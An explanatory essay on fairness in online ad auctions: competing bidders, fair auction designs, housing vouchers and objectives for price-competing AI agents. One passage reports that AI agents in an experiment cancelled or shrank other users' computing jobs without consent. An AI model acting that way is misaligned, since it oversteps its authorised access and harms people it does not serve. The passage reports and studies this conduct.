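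Campaigns with overlapping audiences can interfere with each other. If a young Black woman is on lists of both young voters and Black voters, two of the same advertiser's ads may qualify for one slot. According to *Auction Overlap*, an entry in practitioner Jon Loomer's glossary, Meta enters only the ad with the higher total value, so that advertisers don't bid against themselves. The other campaign may then have trouble spending its budget, and costs can rise. Lists that don't overlap avoid the problem, but each additional trait multiplies the number of lists. Two sexes, six age bands and four racial groups make 48 campaigns, and a budget of $20 a day would give each about 42 cents.

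## When every bidder is fair and the result is not

Audience targets and split budgets correct one advertiser's audience at a time. A regulator who wanted a general rule could not guarantee fair results just by requiring every advertiser to choose its audience fairly and leaving the auction as it is. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that two advertisers can each treat people fairly and still produce an unfair result when they compete for the same slot.

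### Two fair advertisers and one slot

Dwork and Ilvento apply individual fairness, or similar treatment for similar people, to each advertiser's bids. If an advertiser bids for person u with probability p(u) and for person v with probability p(v), it is fair when

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

D is 0 for two people the advertiser must treat identically and 1 for two people it may treat as differently as it likes. Each kind of ad has its own D, because two people equally qualified for a job may differ greatly in their need for a pram.

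Suppose Maria and Anna are equally qualified for a job, and Maria has just had a baby. An employer bids for both of them every time, so it treats them identically, as its D of 0 requires. A retailer of baby goods bids for Maria 80% of the time and for Anna 20% of the time. This is also fair if the retailer's D for the two women is at least 0.6, which seems reasonable for these products.

The retailer always outbids the employer, so the job ad appears only when the retailer doesn't bid. Maria sees it 20% of the time and Anna 80%. That is a gap of 60 percentage points, although the employer's D allows none.

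Dwork and Ilvento call the violated standard multiple-task fairness. It requires each ad's final audience, after competition, to respect that ad's own D. They prove that for any two kinds of ad and any rule for picking a winner when both advertisers bid, some pair of advertisers will violate this standard when they compete, even though each is fair on its own. This includes random rules and rules that vary from person to person.

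The theorem assumes that an advertiser bidding alone gets the slot and that neither D is trivial (all zeros and ones).

The proof is short when one advertiser always wins. Write p for the retailer's chance of bidding and p′ for the employer's. The job ad reaches u with probability (1 − p(u))p′(u), so the gap between u and v is

[p′(u) − p′(v)] + [p(v)p′(v) − p(u)p′(u)].

The first bracket is the employer's own gap, which its D limits, and competition adds the second. If the employer must treat the two people alike, the first bracket is zero and the second is p′ × (p(v) − p(u)), which for Maria and Anna is 1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.6. If the employer may treat them a little differently, the proof uses an employer already at its limit and a retailer whose preferences widen the gap. A similar argument works for rules that sometimes favour the employer.

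The result shows that some pairs of fair advertisers produce unfair outcomes together, not that every pair does. If the retailer bid for Maria and Anna equally often, the job ad would reach them equally often. But if one advertiser always outbids the other, any two people it treats differently will see the losing advertiser's ad at different rates, even if the losing advertiser must treat them alike. Dwork and Ilvento expect this to happen often in practice, and cite the STEM careers ad as a case. An auditor who examined the employer and the retailer separately would pass both, even though the job ad reaches Maria and Anna at different rates.

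### Drawing the advertiser by lot

In the simplest repair, called RandomizeThenClassify in the paper, the platform draws one advertiser at random, using the same probabilities for every viewer, and only that advertiser then decides whether to show its ad. If the employer is drawn with probability q, its ad reaches u with probability q × p′(u). The gap between two people is then q times the employer's own gap, so it can't exceed the employer's D. This proof works for any number of advertisers, and the platform doesn't need to know any advertiser's D.

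With even odds, the lot gives Maria and Anna the same chance of seeing the job ad:

| | Maria: job ad | Maria: baby ad | Maria: empty | Anna: job ad | Anna: baby ad | Anna: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bidder wins | 20% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Lot | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Lot, with unused slots passed on | 60% | 40% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The drawback is that a quarter of the slots stay empty and the retailer shows half as many ads. Passing the empty slots to the employer brings back a 30-point gap, because the retailer leaves more of Anna's slots unused than Maria's. The platform could safely fill the empty slots only with ads that nobody needs equal access to.

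Choosing the winner by lottery would be worse with many advertisers. With 50 advertisers and even odds, a job ad could appear in at most 2% of slots, however much the employer was willing to pay. The method is useful mainly as proof that a fair combination exists.

Dwork and Ilvento also describe a repair in which the losing bidder changes how it chooses people, which requires the advertisers to coordinate. In the example, the employer could level down by bidding for Anna only a quarter of the time, so that both women saw the job ad 20% of the time.

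### Several fair decisions about the same person

Fair decisions can also combine badly when they all use the same standard. Someone who applies to several lenders mainly needs one of them to say yes. Suppose D allows a gap of 10 points between two applicants, and each lender approves one of them with a probability of 20% and the other with a probability of 10%. If the lenders decide independently, the chances of at least one approval are:

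| Lenders | First applicant | Second applicant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 26 |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 40 | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The gap grows well past its limit before it shrinks, and most people apply to only a few lenders. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any nontrivial D, some set of fair lenders will break the limit. They also show that adding a fair lender keeps the whole system fair if the existing lenders are fair as a group, everybody already has at least a 50% chance of an approval somewhere, and the new lender also gives everybody at least a 50% chance.

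Equal average approval rates can also produce unequal results when people apply to more than one lender. Suppose a lender gives every member of one group a 75% chance of approval. In a second group, it always approves the same half of the members and gives the rest a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. But if everyone applies to two such lenders that decide independently, about 94% of the first group and only 87.5% of the second can expect at least one approval.

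Seeing many ad slots helps Maria if the retailer decides afresh each time whether to bid for her. She would then have an 89% chance of seeing the job ad at least once in ten slots. Dwork and Ilvento think this repetition makes advertising less exposed to this kind of unfairness, provided nobody is systematically excluded. But a retailer that has identified Maria as a new mother will probably bid for her every time, and then her chance of seeing the job ad is no higher over ten slots than over one.

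### The mothers an equal audience can miss

Competition also exposes a weakness in audience targets based on sex. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are qualified for a job, and 200 of the women are new mothers whose slots the retailer always wins. The job ad reaches 60% of the men and 60% of the other 800 women, so it reaches 48% of the women overall.

The employer notices the shortfall and raises its bid for women until the ad reaches 75% of the 800 who aren't new mothers. The ad has now reached 600 men and 600 women, so the skew is gone by the usual measure, but none of the new mothers have seen it.

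Dwork and Ilvento give this example without the numbers. They note that employers are unlikely to have data on who is a parent and may be forbidden to collect it, while retailers can legitimately target parents. So neither the employer nor an auditor whose data records only sex can easily detect the problem. New fathers may be unaffected, so looking at all parents together could understate the problem.

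### Group limits inside the auction

Celis and colleagues propose changing how the auction picks its winner. For each advertiser, the platform sets a minimum and maximum share of the ad's audience that may come from each group. It can exempt some advertisers, so a retailer could still target women while employers had to reach both sexes.

They prove which auction earns the platform the most under such limits, among auctions where bidders do best by stating their true values. It builds on a result by the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that a seller maximises revenue by ranking bidders on their "virtual values" instead of their bids. If F(v) is the probability that an advertiser's value is below v, and f(v) is the density at v, the virtual value is

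φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

The fair version adds a fixed shift to φ for each combination of advertiser and group, and the advertiser with the highest total wins. When an advertiser has to reach more women, its shift is positive for women and negative for men, just as the single bidder's audience target raised one bid and lowered the other.

Suppose the college's bids for women are spread evenly from $0 to $10 CPM and a retailer's from $0 to $20. Their virtual values are 2v − 10 and 2v − 20. If the college bids $6 and the retailer $12, their virtual values are 2 and 4, so the retailer wins and pays $11, the lowest bid that would still have won. If the platform adds a shift of 3 to the college's virtual value, the college wins with a total of 5 and pays $5.50, half of what the platform would have earned from the retailer for that slot.

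The platform must know every viewer's group and the pattern of each advertiser's bids for each group to find the right shifts. The theorem also assumes that advertisers' values are independent and that virtual values rise with bids. Celis and colleagues give an algorithm to calculate the shifts and prove that it comes close to the best revenue in a reasonable number of steps.

They estimated the cost by running simulations with records of Yahoo! search auctions from 2002 and 2003. The records don't describe viewers, so they treated pairs of related keywords as if they were two groups of people. In 3,282 pairs where the usual auction gave lopsided results, forcing every advertiser to win both keywords equally often cost less than 5% of revenue and hardly changed the advertisers' total shares of the slots.

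That is encouraging, but the loss could be larger in the markets discussed here. The researchers excluded advertisers that had placed fewer than 1,000 bids on a keyword or won less than 5% of its auctions, so the simulations included no bidder as small as the college. They also explain that balance costs little when an advertiser bids similar amounts for both groups, because the auction can then exchange slots of nearly equal value. Each exchange costs more where retailers will pay twice as much to reach women.

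Limits on shares don't help the new mothers either, unless the platform makes them a separate group. The method allows that, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups, as it does with split budgets. Celis and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't account for campaigns that start and finish at different times.

### Limits in the bidder's strategy

Nasr and Tschantz put the limit in the bidding software and leave the auction unchanged. Their strict version requires that, after every auction, the number of men's slots and the number of women's slots the advertiser has won differ by no more than K. A looser version compares the share of men's slots the advertiser has won with the share of women's slots, and bases the allowed disparity on the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring.

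Because the limit holds at every moment, winning one slot can let a bidder win others later. In their example, a bidder values every slot at 20, while rivals bid 5 for men and 21 for women. With K = 1 and a woman followed by two men, a bidder that never bids above its value is outbid for the woman, wins one man and then has to stop, for a surplus of 15. If it bids 22 for the woman, it wins her at a loss of 1 but can then win both men, for a total surplus of 29.

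Nasr and Tschantz prove that the best bid is the slot's own value plus the expected gain in future surplus from winning it. They have no general proof that their method of calculating this gain always converges, though it did in their tests.

The advertiser bears most of the cost of the limits. In simulations where rivals preferred women, this cost grew as women became scarcer, because rivals took the few slots and the advertiser had to stop bidding for men. The platform lost at most 0.7% of its revenue, and in most cases lost nothing. Its revenue rose when more advertisers adopted the limits.

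The simulations are weak evidence about real costs. Nasr and Tschantz also used the Yahoo! records, but they had no data on viewers, so they had to assign the same prices to men and women. The runs in which women cost more to reach relied on invented bids.

The rise in revenue also suggests a problem if everyone used this strategy. In the simple market, the college's audience target won it 83 more impressions among women, all of them from rivals. Some of those rivals could be employers with neutral goals, whose own audiences would then include fewer women. If all employers adopted the limits, they would raise one another's prices for the same women, and much of the extra spending would go to the platform.

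### Similar chances for similar viewers

Suppose a bank advertising a job bids $1.05 for Maria and $0.95 for Anna, while an insurer advertising another job bids $1 for each. If the highest bidder wins, Maria sees only the bank's job and Anna only the insurer's.

*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) replaces this rule with proportional allocation. In its simplest form, each ad's chance of appearing is its bid divided by the sum of all the bids. The bank's ad then reaches Maria 51% of the time and Anna 49%.

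An auction can be designed to guarantee that if every advertiser's bids for two people are within a ratio of (1 + d)/(1 − d), the chance of seeing an ad from any given set differs between those people by at most d. If that limit is 10 percentage points, each advertiser's higher bid can be up to 22% above its lower one. The platform relies on the bids to reflect how similar people are, so it doesn't have to decide that itself, and someone else can audit the bids.

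The guarantee covers sets of ads because small gaps on single ads can add up. If the rule limited only the gap for each ad, an employer could post ten versions of one job, each shown to men 5 points more often than to equally qualified women. Every version would pass, but the total gap could reach 50 points. The same thing could happen without bad intent if ten employers offering well-paid jobs each had ads that were shown slightly more often to men.

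Proportional allocation becomes wasteful when there are many bidders. If one advertiser values a slot at $1 and 100 others value it at 10 cents, the top bidder wins only 9% of the time, and the average value of the ad shown is 18 cents. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* offers a better rule. It starts by giving every ad the whole slot, then cuts the ads' shares until they add up to one slot, with the lowest-valued ads losing the most. In the version where each ad's loss is inversely proportional to its value, the top bidder in this example wins 90% of the time and the average value is 91 cents.

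That version does worst when many rivals each value the slot at half as much as the top bidder does. If each rival's value is a fraction x of the top bidder's, the rule achieves 1 − x + x² of the greatest possible value, which reaches its minimum of 75% when x is one-half. The paper proves that the rule never achieves less than 75%, whatever the bids, and that with many bidders, no rule with the same fairness guarantee and no advance knowledge of the bids can do noticeably better. In simulations on Yahoo! auction data, inverse proportional allocation kept over 90% of the value across a wide range of settings.

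*Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg, 2022) extends the approach to pages with several ad slots and gives an efficient way to calculate what each advertiser pays.

These rules help much less against the price effect, because their guarantee weakens as bids diverge. If every advertiser's values for two people are within a factor of λ, the 75% version limits the gap for any ad to 1 − 1/λ². The limit is 9 points when the values are within 5% of each other, but 75 points when one advertiser values a woman twice as highly as a man. If the retailer doesn't bid for one of them at all, the rule doesn't limit the gap.

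The result may still be better than the guarantee. Suppose an employer values a man and a woman at $1 each, and a retailer values the man at $1 and the woman at $2. If the highest bidder wins and ties are broken at random, the man sees the employer's job ad half the time and the woman never sees it. Under inverse proportional allocation, he still sees it half the time and she sees it a third of the time. With equal numbers of men and women online, the job ad's audience would be 60% men instead of 100%.

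### Letting viewers choose

Employers and retailers belong to different categories of advertiser, and each category has its own measure of which people are similar. Enforcing fairness in every category at once can greatly reduce the value the platform produces. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan give an example with nine specialists, each of interest to one of nine categories, and a tenth person of interest to all nine. The tenth person has only one ad slot to divide among the categories, so their chance of seeing an ad from each category averages at most one in nine. Each category must treat its specialist the same way it treats the tenth person, so the specialists get the same low chances. The platform ends up with at most 20% of the value it could have had, and the tenth person is no better off.

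In their alternative, the platform asks viewers which categories they care about. It then guarantees each viewer at least as good a chance as anyone else of seeing ads from that viewer's chosen categories, taken together. In the worst case, the platform loses half the value if each viewer names one category, and three-quarters if each names three. It loses nothing if ads outside a viewer's chosen categories are worthless to it because the viewer won't click on them. The platform can then show the highest-bidding category among those the viewer chose, and use proportional allocation to divide the slot within it.

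If Maria and Anna both choose jobs, this rule shows them only job ads, however much the retailer bids for Maria. But if Maria chooses both jobs and baby goods, the rule protects only her total for the two categories. The platform can satisfy it by showing her only ads for prams, and has reason to because the retailer bids more.

### Who pays and who could cheat

The remedies differ in who bears the cost and what information they require:

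| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Information required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the advertiser by lot | Platform and advertisers, through empty slots | None about viewers' groups | Theorem |
| Group limits in the auction | Platform and displaced rivals | Viewers' groups, and every advertiser's bid pattern for each group | Theorem on the best auction; simulated cost |
| Limits in the bidder's strategy | Advertiser that adopts them, and rivals facing higher prices | Viewers' groups, and the pattern of rival bids | Theorem on the best bid; simulated cost |
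| Proportional allocation | Platform and high bidders, especially in crowded auctions | Bids, checked by an outside auditor | Theorems |
| Inverse proportional allocation | Platform and high bidders | Bids, checked by an outside auditor | Theorems and simulations |
| Viewers' chosen categories | Platform and advertisers outside those categories | Each viewer's choices | Theorems |

Most of these auctions can charge prices that leave an advertiser no reason to misstate its value, but advertisers could still cheat in other ways. Under group limits, an advertiser could meet its quota of women with an ad designed to appeal only to men. The platform would also have to learn bid patterns from past auctions, so an advertiser might gain by bidding below its true value while the platform was learning.

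Rules that use bids to judge which people are similar fail if the bids themselves discriminate, and Chawla and colleagues leave open how to enforce fair bidding. Inverse proportional allocation doesn't always prevent the trick of posting one job many times, but its designers can protect sets of ads that the platform specifies in advance.

An employer could even use competition between its own ads to steer women away from a job. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that wants men for a technical job and also advertises a team management job for which many women are qualified. If the management ad wins most of the ad slots shown to women, few women see the technical ad. Each ad might look fair by its own standard, even though the employer has only one management job to offer.

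Nasr and Tschantz think platforms are more likely to adjust the bids of advertisers who ask for it than to redesign an auction they chose for profit. Meta's correction system for housing ads also adjusts bids, but at the expense of advertisers who never asked for it. Imana and colleagues cite research by Peysakhovich and others showing that fairness rules in such markets can discourage advertisers from participating. If higher costs drove employers away, both men and women would see fewer job ads, and no measure based on audience shares would show the loss.

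## Writing objectives for agents that compete through prices

The price effect can also occur outside advertising. It requires four conditions: something scarce has a price, a buyer can choose which people or places to spend money on, rivals want some of those people or places more than others, and the buyer's objective counts them all equally.

Suppose a charity tells its purchasing software to deliver as many hot meals as possible on a fixed budget, and the software hires couriers by the trip. Restaurants in the north of the town also hire couriers each evening, which raises the price of trips there, so the software sends most of the meals south. If the charity had to feed every household on a list, the restaurants would raise its costs without changing who ate. If the restaurants hired evenly across the town, they would raise the price of every trip by the same amount, and the charity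 would deliver fewer meals but favour neither side.

A longer drive north could produce a similar skew without any rivals. But the distance stays the same from week to week, while a few new restaurants can raise the price of a trip north for reasons unrelated to who is hungry.

### One rent cap for a whole city

American housing vouchers are a real example of this problem. A voucher helps a low-income household pay its rent, up to a cap. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) traditionally based the cap on rents across a whole metropolitan area, so it was the same in every neighbourhood, just as the college's single bid is the same for men and women. Where better-off renters had pushed rents well above the cap, a voucher wasn't enough to rent a home.

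In a 2016 rule, HUD reported that most voucher holders lived where rents were low but poverty was generally high. It had already tried raising the cap by 7 or 8% across whole areas with high concentrations of voucher holders, but this had not solved the problem. Similarly, bidding moderately more for everyone did not balance the college's audience.

Voucher holders faced other barriers besides the rent cap. *Recent Articles on Small Area Fair Market Rents* (2024), a collection of abstracts from the Poverty & Race Research Action Council, summarises a randomised trial in Seattle by Bergman, Chetty and colleagues. Helping families with their search, with landlords and with short-term costs raised the share who moved to neighbourhoods with better prospects from 15% to 53%. In Washington, DC, Aliprantis, Martin and Phillips found that most landlords in such neighbourhoods screened out voucher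 holders. An extra $450 a month made no difference to the average landlord, but it attracted enough landlords to equalise the flow of voucher holders into high-rent and low-rent areas.

Computing time for AI could become another market of this kind. *Inference Auctions* (2026) proposes selling it by auction, with software that turns a user's remaining budget into bids, as advertising software does. Suppose a company set this software to answer as many customer requests as possible, and rivals bid most during European office hours. Customers in Europe might then get the slowest service, even though the objective doesn't distinguish between regions.

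There are few rules for dividing resources among the AI agents that buy them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent prove its identity, reach a resource and pay for it, but none that determines which agents get a resource when many want it.

### Five instructions and three prices

An audience target can take several forms, which behave differently when rivals change their bids. In the college's market, the highest rival bid for a man's slot is spread evenly between $0 and $10 CPM, and the top of the range for a woman's slot has so far been $20. The table shows how many impressions go to men and then to women if the top of the women's range moves to $15 or $25. The budget is $1.20 in every row except the last.

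| Instruction | Women's range up to $15 | Up to $20 | Up to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 379 and 253 | 400 and 200 | 414 and 166 |
| Bid twice as much for women | 256 and 341 | 283 and 283 | 304 and 243 |
| Spend $0.40 on men, $0.80 on women | 283 and 327 | 283 and 283 | 283 and 253 |
| Reach equal numbers | 310 and 310 | 283 and 283 | 262 and 262 |
| Reach 283 of each | 283 and 283, for $1.00 | 283 and 283, for $1.20 | 283 and 283, for $1.40 |

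At a top price of $20, the four instructions with a target give identical results, so a trial at that price could not distinguish them.

Without a target, the college gets the most impressions in total, but it shifts spending to men when women become more expensive to reach. As a result, men gain 14 impressions and women lose 34.

A fixed bid ratio preserves only the college's relative willingness to pay. The two-to-one ratio was right for one set of prices. If rivals compete less for women, the same ratio makes women 57% of the audience, and if rivals compete more, women fall to 44%.

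Fixed budgets protect the money set aside for each group. When the price of reaching women changes, men's impressions stay the same because the men's 40 cents can't be spent on women. The whole effect falls on women, who get fewer impressions when the price rises and more when it falls.

A rule requiring equal numbers of impressions for men and women keeps the audience balanced but lets the market determine its size. Fifty impressions for each group, or none, would also satisfy the rule. When impressions for women become more expensive, each group receives 21 fewer, and the total falls to 524, the lowest of any instruction on the $1.20 budget.

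The last instruction sets a minimum number for each group and lets the market determine the cost. Every $5 added to the top of the women's range adds 20 cents to the bill. A minimum therefore requires spare money, a spending limit and an instruction for when the limit is too low. If the college had only $1.20 to spend at the highest price, the minimum alone wouldn't determine whether to keep the numbers equal at 262 or keep 283 women and cut men to 200.

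The software also needs an instruction for spending any money left after it meets the floor. When the women's range runs only to $15, meeting the floor costs $1.00 and leaves 20 cents. If the college tells the software to buy as many impressions as possible with that 20 cents, the software spends it all on men, who end up with 346 impressions, compared with 283 for women.

A floor must also specify the groups it protects. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) considers an employment agency that offers training on a limited budget and must reach a minimum share of unemployed people. The minimum stops the agency from spending everything on a few people with large expected gains, but the agency could still meet it by choosing whoever is cheapest to train. Similarly, a floor of 566 total impressions would not help women in the college's original market, because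 the campaign with no target already reaches 600 people.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user's AI agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources. After such an auction, nobody should prefer what someone else bought with the same money. This protects people from richer users, and partly from those with more capable agents. But equal money buys less for someone who needs what many others want, just as the college's equal budgets bought fewer impressions among women than among men.

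### When one agent's target raises another's price

An advertiser that meets an audience target by winning women's slots from rivals can also skew the rivals' audiences. Suppose several employers adopt a rule of reaching equal numbers of women and men. They bid more for women and less for men, and the top rival bid rises from $20 to $25 for women and falls from $10 to $8 for men.

A public library also advertises in this market, with $1.20 and no target. It reached 400 men and 200 women before the employers' change and reaches 477 men and 153 women after it, so its audience goes from 67% to 76% men although the library has changed nothing. If the library adopts the employers' rule, it reaches 270 of each. It would have reached 283 of each if the employers had not made their change.

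These price changes are invented, and one college's campaign would hardly move prices in a real market. The effect becomes serious when a platform applies the same target to thousands of campaigns, as Meta did for housing ads, or when one buyer is very large.

Housing vouchers offer evidence from a real market that one buyer's target can change prices for people it was never meant to affect. HUD later required 24 metropolitan areas to set voucher rent caps by ZIP code, with higher caps in more expensive neighbourhoods. In a 2024 study listed by PRRAC, JoonYup Park found that the change reduced separation by income and race, but also raised rents in high-rent areas and lowered them in low-rent areas. Among households without vouchers, better-off ones lost slightly from higher living costs, while poorer ones gained from lower rents.

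*FairMarket-RL* (2025) supports this with a simulation of electricity trading. Two sellers learned to set prices for one buyer, while a language model scored how fairly they behaved. When the sellers' rewards began to include fairness to the buyer, they cut their prices and met the buyer's demand in full. When the rewards also gave full weight to fairness between sellers, the two sellers' returns converged. Both sellers had the new objective, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen to a seller without it.

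An agent's target can also fail the people it is meant to help, even without prices. Dwork and Ilvento describe lenders that are each fair on their own but unfair together. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) finds that shared models can have the same effect.

Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants in both of two groups. For the first group, the lenders use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, so both refuse only 4% of creditworthy applicants. For the second group, both lenders buy the same model and refuse the same 20% of creditworthy applicants. Each lender treats the groups equally, but 96% of creditworthy people in the first group get at least one offer and only 80% in the second.

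The gap depends on how closely the lenders' decisions agree within each group. If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between their decisions about creditworthy people in the two groups, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two lenders' decisions, then

gap = σ₁ × σ₂ × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|.

In the example, each σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the correlations are 1 and 0, so the gap is 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A similar gap can arise when both lenders serve everyone in one group but each serves only part of the other, because fewer people in the second group can apply to both.

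Gradwohl and colleagues also ran experiments on data from Lending Club, an American lending company, and found that correcting each lender's model separately often widened the gap in who received at least one offer. This result matters for AI agents because many run on the same few models. If those agents made the same mistakes about the same people, testing each agent for equal treatment would not reveal the harm.

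### Evidence from markets of AI agents

Most recent experiments with AI agents measure prices, profits or total output. They don't give an agent a neutral objective and two groups of people whom rivals value differently, so they are only indirect evidence about skew.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to showing a skew between groups of people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In two of four parallel markets, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

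People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for Opus users. Participants carried out only the deals from a market where everyone had Opus, so the losses in the mixed markets were hypothetical. Unlike the college's problem, the gap came from the quality of the agents and not from what rivals wanted.

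*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), the gap was between sellers and buyers. When language models did all the bidding in a simulated energy market, sellers gradually pushed prices above the level that equilibrium theory predicts and took a growing share of the gains.

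An agent's behaviour can also depend on which rivals it meets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulates markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one pairing, an agent that could see its rival's prices settled one step below a rival at the price ceiling, and prices stayed near the monopoly level. Other combinations produced different patterns. The simulations show that such differences can occur but not how often, because each result comes from a single run.

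Experiments without prices give clearer evidence that agents can do worse together than tests of each agent alone suggest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the greatest possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

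These scores measure the group's total, not how evenly it served its members. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an objective based on total value can reward an agent for taking resources from other people. In groups of four, Opus 5 agents spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or GPT agents did.

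Teams of four and eight rose above the single agent's score when their lead agent was told to create the most value and to rank jobs by value. This remedy is hard to apply in an open market, where no one directs all the buyers.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping by using the same full set of prompts in two conditions and changing only how the agents were grouped. Each group had nine agents, each agent could complete up to eight jobs, and every agent's prompt included a number. In one condition all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other their numbers differed.

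With Sol, an OpenAI model, the agents chose option A almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). But none of the 24 groups with a common number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did. Testing each prompt alone would have shown no difference. The experiment measured groups' total output and involved no prices or disadvantaged group, but it is good evidence against relying on tests of one agent at a time.

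### From objective to working instruction

Anyone writing an objective for an agent that competes through prices should first name the people whose outcomes matter. A platform's categories may not be the right ones. Corpus and Koenecke note that a public agency may care about Spanish speakers rather than an ethnic group, or may want an audience that reflects what local people consider fair. A large buyer should also consider people outside its audience, such as the renters without vouchers whose rents changed.

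The next decision is which quantity to protect when prices rise. If a certain number of people in every group need to hear about a service, the objective should set a floor for each group and let the budget rise. If the budget can't grow and the balance between groups matters most, the total number of people reached has to fall. The instruction should also specify what the software does when it can't meet the target, because otherwise it will follow whatever default its designers chose.

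The person writing the objective should then forecast a range of prices. In the college's market, a budget of $1.60 would meet the floor of 283 men and 283 women as long as the top rival bid for women was no more than $30. Real forecasts are less certain, particularly when the rivals are AI agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that simulated markets of such agents settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people do.

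Rivals may also respond to the agent itself. The budget-pacing rule described earlier, which scales every bid by one factor, is optimal in second-price auctions if rivals do not respond to it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) points out that a rival can predict that factor if its update rule is fixed. A forecast based on how rivals bid last month may be wrong once they react.

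*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that share a resource without prices. It found that the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents determined whether more sophisticated agents reduced or increased overload. Developers can estimate this ratio before they release an agent and use it to predict congestion, but they can't use it to predict who will lose from that congestion.

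The agent then needs a test among rivals, and an ordinary A/B test can be misleading. Suppose every employer on a platform has an audience that is 67% men. The platform gives half of them a rule to reach equal numbers of men and women, and prices change as they did for the library. Audiences become 50% men for employers with the rule and 76% men for the others. The rule has removed 17 points of skew from the first group and added 9 to the second, so the 26-point difference between the groups overstates how much skew the rule removed.

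*Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024) explains that budgets link all the buyers' results in this way, so the analysis has to treat the whole market as one unit. *LACRM* (2026) reduced the problem on a large shopping platform by sorting advertisers into clusters of close competitors and assigning each whole cluster to one side of the test. Where no such clusters exist, a platform can alternate the whole market between the old rule and the new one.

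Replaying old auctions is cheaper than a live test but can't replace one. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a higher minimum price, which may use up advertisers' budgets early and so weaken bidding later in the day. Records of past auctions don't contain that response. They can help explain an old skew, as in the recalculation suggested for Meta, but they are less reliable for predicting what a new objective will do.

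Developers without a platform of their own can start with a simulation. *MiniCorp* (2026) has AI agents run shops that bid for search ads in second-price auctions and can run out of money partway through a week. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers an open-source market in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. To study skew, a developer would have to divide the simulated customers into groups and let rivals value the groups differently. The developer should also vary the mix of rivals between runs and give some rivals their own audience targets.

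After release, someone has to keep checking the number of people reached in each group, what each group costs, and the total. Complaints are a poor substitute, as the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market showed. Looking only at each group's share can also miss people who have dropped out. Geyer, Dastrup and Finkel, in a study on PRRAC's list, found that after caps by ZIP code came in, households left the voucher programme sooner. The effect was largest among working-age adults and in areas with low or moderate rents. Figures on where the remaining voucher holders lived would not have counted the households that left.

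How often to revise depends on how fast prices move and how much data is available for each revision. Nasr and Tschantz had their simulated bidder update its estimates of rivals' bids every two days. That interval suits an advertiser in many auctions better than one that reaches a few hundred people. The college could review its campaign weekly and use an instruction such as "Reach at least 283 men and 283 women for no more than $1.60. Spend any money left over on equal numbers of both. If the money won't cover the minimum, keep the numbers equal and alert the staff."
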